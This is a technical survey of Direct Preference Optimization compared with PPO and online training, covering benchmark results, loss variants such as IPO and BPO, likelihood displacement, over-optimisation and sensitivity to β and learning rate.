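In early 2024, DPO models did well on academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial assistants used reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues asked whether PPO's poor results in academic work came from bad implementations. They compared the methods on two dialogue data sets and two sets of programming problems. In their iterative version of DPO, the model generates new responses, a reward model or program tests label them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

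| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dialogue: safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety dialogue: helpfulness relative to a public model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved within five attempts | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
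| Contest problems solved, ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue rows use Llama 2 7B, and the programming rows use Code Llama 34B. PPO came first on every measure except the safety rate, where iterative DPO matched it but was much less helpful. When GPT-4 compared general dialogue responses directly, it preferred PPO to plain DPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, and the rest were ties.

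DPO's safety result depended heavily on the starting model and the data. When the starting model had been fine-tuned on an unrelated instruction set, only 55.4% of its responses after DPO were safe. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference data raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe brought it to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe brought it to 95.8% but made the model less helpful.

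PPO's results also depended heavily on how it was set up. With a batch size of 64, the basic version solved only 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, less than half as many as the fine-tuned model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and updating the reference model to slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Someone who tried only the basic version could reasonably have concluded that PPO didn't work.

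The study showed that a well-tuned PPO could beat DPO on the models of the time, but its programming results are weak evidence for comparing the two objectives. PPO learned from test results on its own programs, while DPO's pairs for the contest problems came from correct and incorrect solutions in the data set. The DPO-trained model often wrote meaningless code, and its pass rate of zero looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the DPO loss. The researchers also put more work into tuning PPO's settings; for DPO, they mainly varied the starting model and the data.

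### Offline and online training

Plain DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs. PPO is online, meaning it samples responses from the current policy during training and gets them labelled, usually by a reward model. A comparison of the two therefore changes both the loss and the data. Iterative DPO beat plain DPO wherever the study ran both, apart from a slight loss of helpfulness, which suggests that part of PPO's advantage comes from fresh samples.

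*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of the data by using the same loss for online and offline training. The loss is IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error and pulls the difference of log-ratios towards a fixed value. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human labellers, labelled existing response pairs from four public data sets. Offline training fitted a 770-million-parameter policy directly to these labels. Online training used them to train a second preference model, which labelled the policy's own samples.

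Online training gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate on all four tasks. The difference was largest on summarisation and helpful dialogue. The offline results combined runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed configuration, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain why offline training did worse.

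Swamy and colleagues found a similar gap using DPO itself. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint and training both on the same human preferences. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and paired the best with the worst. All other settings were the same as for offline DPO. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the amount of preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without new human labels.

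These results are puzzling because the reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the original pairs, so generating more responses and labelling them with that model can't add information about what people want.

### Competing explanations of the gap

Tang and colleagues first tested whether coverage explained the online advantage. They saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Although only the order of the data had changed, most of the online advantage disappeared, except on a data set of chatbot comparisons, where the shuffled data came close to online performance. A small amount of shuffling did not reduce performance, so the responses need not come from exactly the current policy.

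Better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. When Tang and colleagues built the offline pairs from the output of a fully trained online policy, the new policy improved only slightly on the fine-tuned model. It did better when at least one response in each pair came from the model at the start of training. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters. Training only on the winning response still left a gap on most tasks, but with this method, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The problem with stale data therefore seems to depend partly on the contrastive loss, which also trains against the losing response.

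Offline policies also identified the preferred response in a fixed pair more accurately than online policies did (60–70% versus around or below 50%), but the online policies generated better responses. A low DPO loss means that a policy ranks the pairs in the data well, but ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of response quality.

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is essential. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how the samples help, since the reward model's labels contain no new information. They also tested whether extra samples simply make optimisation easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate, which counts against that explanation.

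Their own explanation is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. A reward model may learn a fairly simple rule for good summaries from limited data, and online training then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the pairs. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the implicit rewards of DPO policies.

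If this explanation is right, the gap should close when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. For two-word summaries, a round of online DPO improved the offline policy by about one percentage point at most. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO did not improve the policy, although another pass of offline training helped slightly, so there was still room for gains.

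The two null results are good evidence that fresh samples are not sufficient. They fit the proposed explanation, but also a simpler one, that online training helps only when the reward model is accurate enough to correct the policy. Two-word summaries may also leave little room for improvement. A better reward model does not explain everything, because training on Tang and colleagues' shuffled data lost most of the benefit even though the same preference model labelled it. Together, the experiments suggest that online training needs both a reward model that generalises better than the policy and responses close to what the policy currently produces.

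### When DPO matches reinforcement learning

The DPO loss works with pairs from any source, so developers can run it on fresh samples. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with reinforcement learning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and varied how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. Offline DPO never updated that model, online DPO updated it after every training step, and semi-online versions updated it every 5 to 100 steps.

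For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Performance on general instructions was measured with AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model, here a version of GPT-4, to compare responses with a fixed opponent's and corrects for length.

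| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well on mathematics. On general instructions, DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval, but the order on ArenaHard depended on which model judged the responses. Semi-online DPO reached 58.9% on Math500 even with updates only every 100 steps. Standard DPO was weaker in this setting because its data was stale, while the loss itself was competitive with reinforcement learning. The experiments cover only one 8-billion-parameter model, so the results may not hold for larger models or long agent tasks.

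Semi-online training also makes generation easier to organise, because many machines can produce responses in parallel without waiting for each weight update. It still requires sampling and labelling, which offline DPO avoids. Offline DPO can reuse a fixed data set and learn from responses a different model wrote, whereas the usual policy-gradient methods need samples from the current policy or a recent version of it. For a team without reinforcement learning infrastructure, these advantages may matter more than a few points of performance.

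*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2024 in which a few large rounds of sampling also worked. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several responses per prompt, GPT-4o rated them along with one of its own, and a DPO update used pairs with clearly different ratings. Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o also judged the final evaluation, which may have inflated the result, and each figure comes from a single run. In separate ablations, removing GPT-4o's own responses, leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, or keeping only pairs that GPT-4o's response won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points.

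### DPO in released models

Recent technical reports describe DPO as one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained its reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards. It found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage show what DPO contributed.

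| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

DPO produced most of the total gain in programming and more than half of the gain in mathematics, but made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning reversed that decline but lost part of the improvement in chat. Olmo 3.1, a later version, reached 78.1 on AIME and 93.8 on IFEval, while its chat score fell back to its pre-DPO level of 69.1. The stages seem to improve partly different abilities, and a long final stage can undo some of DPO's gains.

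*Olmo 3* notes that most other open reasoning models use only some of these stages. OpenThoughts3 and S1 stopped after supervised fine-tuning, and SmolLM used DPO without reinforcement learning. Both the Instruct and Thinking versions of Mellum 2 go straight from supervised fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can check the answer to every training prompt, so training needs no reward model, whose errors could overwhelm the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes skipping preference tuning as common for reasoning and agent work with checkable rewards.

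Preference training is still useful when no program can check the answer, as with the quality of an open-ended reply, but even there DPO competes with reinforcement learning. In its stage for open-ended quality, *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a publicly available reward model instead of DPO, so that the reward applies to the policy's own responses rather than a fixed data set. This stage leaves out instruction-following and agent prompts because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints.

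## How DPO training can go wrong

DPO with fresh samples is close to reinforcement learning, but offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, usually with one label each. The DPO loss has two weaknesses on such data. It keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios grows, however large the gap already is. It also depends only on this gap, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely.

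### Why a fixed label has no finite optimum

The loss for one pair, $-\log \sigma(m)$, always decreases as the reward gap $m$ grows. It is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10, and it never reaches zero. If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model requires its reward to be infinitely higher than the other's, and the policy that fits this gap gives the losing response a probability of zero.

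Conflicting labels would give the loss a finite optimum. If 80% of labellers prefer the first response and the data contain all their votes, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. With a single label, the observed preference is always 100%, so there is no finite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the same can happen with a handful of labels. With three independent labellers in this example, there is about a 50% chance that all of them pick the first response, in which case the pair again has no finite optimum.

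A larger β doesn't help, because although it reduces the difference in log-ratios needed for a given reward gap, the gap has no upper limit at any β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a tiny policy over three responses on the pairs A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged to always giving A at every β they tried.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, because its reward model uses the same loss. Azar et al. (2023) argue that RLHF is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite rewards that the KL penalty can balance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

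A real DPO run stays near the reference model mostly because training stops early. Shared parameters also help, since widening the gap on one pair can narrow it on a similar pair with the opposite label. The gradient weight on a pair also shrinks as its gap grows. If the gap grows at a rate proportional to this weight, then once it is large, each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. None of these mechanisms measures the KL divergence, so how far the policy drifts depends on details of the training run.

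### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' answer is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. This probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still matters when labels are unanimous. Writing $h$ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, so that $m = \beta h$, the loss for a pair is

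$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's target for $h$ is 5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1. Multiplying by β gives a reward gap of 0.5 in both cases. Suppose two responses each have a reference probability of 0.5, and the first is always preferred. IPO's best policy gives the first response a probability of 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10, while DPO's best policy gives it a probability of 1 at all three values of β.

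A drawback of IPO is that it sets the same target difference in log-ratios for every pair, whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better, and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make extra evidence counterproductive. At β = 0.1 and with a neutral reference model, training on the pairs A over B and B over C puts the log-ratios of A and C 10 apart. Adding the pair A over C, which confirms the order, reduces this distance to 6.7, because IPO now also pulls A and C towards a difference of 5.

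A fixed target may also be too small to correct the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO trains the policy toward the reference model's preference plus a constant. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 10 lower than the rejected one, and the constant is 5, the chosen response is still 5 lower when the loss reaches zero.

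DPO would keep correcting such a pair, but with a shrinking gradient weight. When the policy has closed half of that deficit, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 at β = 0.1, and to 0.08 at β = 0.5, although the rejected response is still more likely. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this "premature satisfaction". So DPO can train for too long on easy pairs and too weakly on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

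### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, β is 0.1, and training changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows.

| Response | Before | After | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −45 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rejected | −50 | −80 | −30 | −3.0 |

The reward gap grows from 0 to 2.5 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.079, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than before. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. IPO doesn't prevent it either. If the log-probabilities had fallen to −45 and −60, $h$ would be exactly 5 and the IPO loss would be zero.

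Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. These might be paraphrases of the chosen response, phrasing the model already tends to produce, or text that no labeller has seen. The chosen response started with a probability of only about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so its own loss hardly matters. The quality of the model's output depends on whether good responses like it also lose probability, and on what replaces them. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the replacements are about as good and catastrophic if they are much worse.

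Some decline in the probability of chosen responses is expected. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) considers the common case in which developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. If those responses then resemble the reference model's own samples, their average log-ratio is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive, so any move away from the reference tends to lower it. In the paper's summarisation experiments, the win rate first rose as this average fell and worsened only after a certain point.

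### Pairs of similar responses

The clearest cases of catastrophic displacement come from a very simple setting. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the preferred one-word answers to prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen answer | Among the answers that gained |
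|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The last row is benign because only the spelling changed. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one answer over a similar one made opposite answers more likely. Earlier explanations attributed this to long responses, large data sets or limited model capacity, but training on one prompt with one-token answers was enough to cause it.

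In their explanation, a model scores each token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with a hidden vector for the text so far. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented example, one coordinate stands for negation and another for emphasis, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1.5, 1) and Yes at (−1, 0). If No is chosen and Never is rejected, the difference is (−0.5, −1). Adding this to the hidden vector lowers the score of Never by 1.75 and the score of No by 0.5, and raises the score of Yes by 0.5. No has gained on Never, as intended, but Yes has gained on both.

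For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H(y)$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the positions of a response, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l) \rangle - \lVert H(y_w) \rVert^2$$

"Unintentional Unalignment" reports experiments with models trained on subsets of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Each subset had a different level of CHES score, which measures how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the chosen responses fell during training, and at the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict whether the chosen responses would become less likely.

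A further experiment tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark, and a judge model marked which were refusals. Each model was then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so much of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal over another.

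Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term on the chosen responses also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Filtering worked only when it removed at least 85% of the pairs. The result may also explain why Xu and colleagues' safety model improved when they removed pairs in which both responses were safe.

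These models are small, and safety data sets don't normally consist mostly of pairs of refusals. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO has a good record. The danger seems greatest when both responses in a pair fall on the same side of the distinction that matters, such as when both are refusals.

### Rejected responses that were already unlikely

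Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the problem to the way DPO pushes down the probability of the rejected response. A softmax turns a model's token scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains most. The following example takes one step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of token D.

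| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, yet A's rises by 0.09. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, although neither was the rejected token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely and when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens.

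To test whether this happens in language models, the researchers trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked several kinds of response that were not in the training data. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. But the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Probability had moved to tokens that were already most likely, which are not necessarily the ones labellers prefer, and this may encourage repetitive text. Eight epochs is a long DPO run, so the shift is probably larger than it would be in normal use.

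The squeezing effect is another reason fresh samples help, because responses written by another model are often unlikely under the policy, while the policy's own samples are not. But sampling from the policy doesn't fully solve the problem, since the refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments came from the models they were training.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model trained the usual way before either had undergone DPO, and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. With either judge, its win rate was lower after six epochs than after four.

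Later work supports the focus on the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, finds squeezing when the rejected response is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the rejected response can remain disproportionately large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to updates against rejected responses along directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

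### Protecting the chosen response

Other remedies change the loss. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), subtracts a penalty from the reward gap whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. With $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the two log-ratios, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_w - \ell_l - \lambda \max(0, -\ell_w)\big]\Big)$$

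In the earlier example, $\ell_w$ is −5 and $\ell_l$ is −30. With λ = 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns the loss to 0.693. While the penalty applies, the chosen response's log-ratio has 1 + λ = 6 times the weight of the rejected one's. Pal and colleagues linked displacement to pairs whose two responses have a small edit distance between them. Razin and colleagues' test is evidence against small edit distance as a general explanation, though their data may have contained few nearly identical pairs.

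Balanced Preference Optimization replaces the reward gap altogether. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, use

$$\min(\hat r_w,\; -\alpha\, \hat r_l), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Each update works only on whichever term is smaller. In the example, the two terms are −0.5 and 3.0α. For any α, the minimum is −0.5 and the logistic loss is 0.974, higher than at the start of training. The next update would raise the chosen response and leave the rejected one alone.

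Sun and colleagues prove that if this minimum is at least γ, the chosen response is at least $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. This bound follows directly from the definition of the minimum and doesn't show that training will reach a positive γ on every pair.

They tested the method on mathematics problems, pairing correct with incorrect answers. The following figures are average accuracies over five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

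| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 35.0% |
| DPO | 41.0% |
| IPO | 43.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.4% |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9% |
| BPO, logistic loss | 44.5% |
| BPO, hinge loss | 46.7% |

The abstract reports a gain of 11.7 points over DPO for this model, but that gain is measured from 35.0%, which is the base model's score. The gain over DPO is 5.7 points, about 4.7 of which come from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems. If both methods use the logistic loss, the gain is 3.5 points, and BPO does no better than DPO-Positive. BPO beat DPO on all four models in the study, so protecting the chosen response probably helps on mathematics, where a correct solution is worth reproducing. BPO's advantage over simpler protections is less certain.

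Making chosen responses more likely is useful only if it improves the model's performance. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examines how the likelihood of responses relates to performance under DPO and IPO, and treats likelihood as something that training can over-optimise.

### Degenerate optima and reward distillation

The missing optimum and likelihood displacement are connected. Fisch and colleagues analyse a data set in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response any probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can go to text outside the data, as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. The assumptions are somewhat realistic, because most prompts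 have only one or a few labels while policies have billions of parameters.

A simple model that ignores word order shows what such text might look like. If the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat", the shared words cancel in the gradient, so DPO raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". With further training, "cat cat cat" gets almost all the probability and the chosen sentence almost none. Real language models use context, but the example shows how contrasting similar responses can favour repetition.

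Their remedy brings back an explicit reward model. They train one on the preference pairs in the usual way, score both responses in each pair, and fit the policy's reward gap to the difference between the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - m\big)^2$$

Here $m$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The target is finite, as in IPO, but it varies between pairs. At β = 0.1, the log-ratios of two responses should differ by 8 if their reward model scores differ by 0.8, and by 1 if the scores differ by 0.1. The rewards can be computed once before training, and the pairs don't need preference labels. If the data cover all possible responses, the policy that minimizes this loss is also the best one under the RLHF objective.

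Distillation alone constrains only the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so both responses can still become less likely. Fisch and colleagues therefore add a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, which grows when the policy gives low probability to responses that the reference model is likely to produce. They call this version pessimistic because it corresponds to optimising against the worst of several plausible reward models. Another version uses an ensemble of reward models and, for each batch, fits the policy to whichever reward model it already matches best.

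The researchers tested these methods on summarisation with deliberately biased data. A reward model provided the true scores, and the longer summary scored higher in 61% of clearly unequal pairs. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the labels favoured shorter summaries, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. Adding the KL penalty to ordinary DPO gave no benefit over distillation, so the explicit reward seems to matter more than the penalty.

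The researchers knew that length was the problem, and the ensemble's members came from subsets with different length biases. This advantage may not carry over to other problems. On a dialogue data set without an added bias, the gain over DPO was small. The ensemble beat the fine-tuned model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO did so in 64.2%.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how over-optimisation affects true quality in RLHF by treating one reward model's scores as the true quality and training a second reward model on its labels. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid over-optimisation.

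Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set. For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. With weak regularisation, most runs performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

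The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did, and the largest IPO model declined little or not at all. This is some of the best evidence that a finite target helps in practice. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than length.

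They found that a formula from Gao and colleagues' work on RLHF also fits these win rates. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. An ordinary quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the result supports the rise and fall more than this exact formula. They saw similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and on Anthropic's dialogue data, but lacked the computing power to test models larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

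One explanation for these failures is that the preference pairs leave out most possible responses. In DPO, the same parameters determine both the implicit reward and the policy, so an error in the reward for unseen responses directly changes what the model writes. In a toy environment with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

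For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the win rate. The result for ranking accuracy agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding. Choosing when to stop training therefore requires judging text that the policy generates at several checkpoints, which brings back some of the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid.

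## How much the results depend on settings and data

Sensitivity is how much the outcome changes between training runs when a developer changes one choice, such as β or the set of preference pairs. Likelihood displacement and over-optimisation, by contrast, develop within a single run. Sensitivity matters for every comparison of DPO variants, since better settings alone can make a new loss look better.

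### β, learning rate and training length

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters across a grid of values for β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the supervised fine-tuned model was 176 points, but the worst settings left the model below the supervised fine-tuned one.

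β affects training in two ways. With $h$ for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, each pair pushes on the policy with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. A larger β makes this push stronger at the start but weaker once the policy has moved.

| Difference in log-ratios, $h$ | Push at β = 0.01 | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
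| 10 | 0.0048 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives that, at a fixed learning rate, the distance the policy moves, $h$, first rises with β and then falls. If training on a pair effectively stops once the push drops below a tolerance τ, the pair stops at $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta/\tau - 1)$. Below β = 2τ, even the first push is too weak to move the policy, and $h$ is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ. With τ = 0.01, the final $h$ is about 28 at β = 0.046, 22 at β = 0.1 and 8 at β = 0.5. The effect is probably weaker with the usual optimiser, Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size.

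The best settings vary widely between setups. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched over both settings in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* and found that these values worked best for DPO.

| Model and task | Best learning rate | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summarisation | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general instructions | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
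| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 |
| Mistral 7B, general instructions | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |

The common default of β = 0.1 is 33 times the best value for Llama 3.1 8B. Copying settings from a related model is also risky. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings could change sharply between neighbouring model sizes and did not hold for a different preference data set. The settings matter less for some tasks. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), β and the learning rate made only modest differences to paraphrase detection, where each response is just a correct or incorrect label.

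Choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs is unreliable. On a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 the worst, the settings chosen this way averaged 0.62 for chat quality, and for the smallest model they were the worst in the grid. Part of the reason is that β itself changes the loss, but the method was still unreliable when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β. The best setting also depends on the goal. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for fixed benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning was five times the best one for chat.

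The number of epochs, or passes over the data, interacts with the learning rate and β. Longer training lets the policy drift further, much as a higher learning rate does. Most of Rafailov and colleagues' weakly regularised runs performed best after a quarter of an epoch, while Ren and Sutherland's performed best after several epochs. An epoch count therefore means little without the learning rate, β and the size of the data set. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings was already informative after 20–30% of training, so developers can stop weak candidates early.

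### The choice of reference model

The reference model affects an update only through the pair's gradient weight. If it assigns the chosen response a log-probability 10 higher than the rejected response, the reward gap is positive only when the policy's log-probability difference exceeds 10. A different reference model therefore changes which pairs have the largest gradient weights, even if the data and the policy stay the same.

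Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, plotted the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses during training. The difference fluctuated and didn't consistently favour the chosen response, which they count as a limitation of DPO. But in DPO's derivation, the reference model is only the model from which the KL penalty measures divergence, and it doesn't need to predict preferences.

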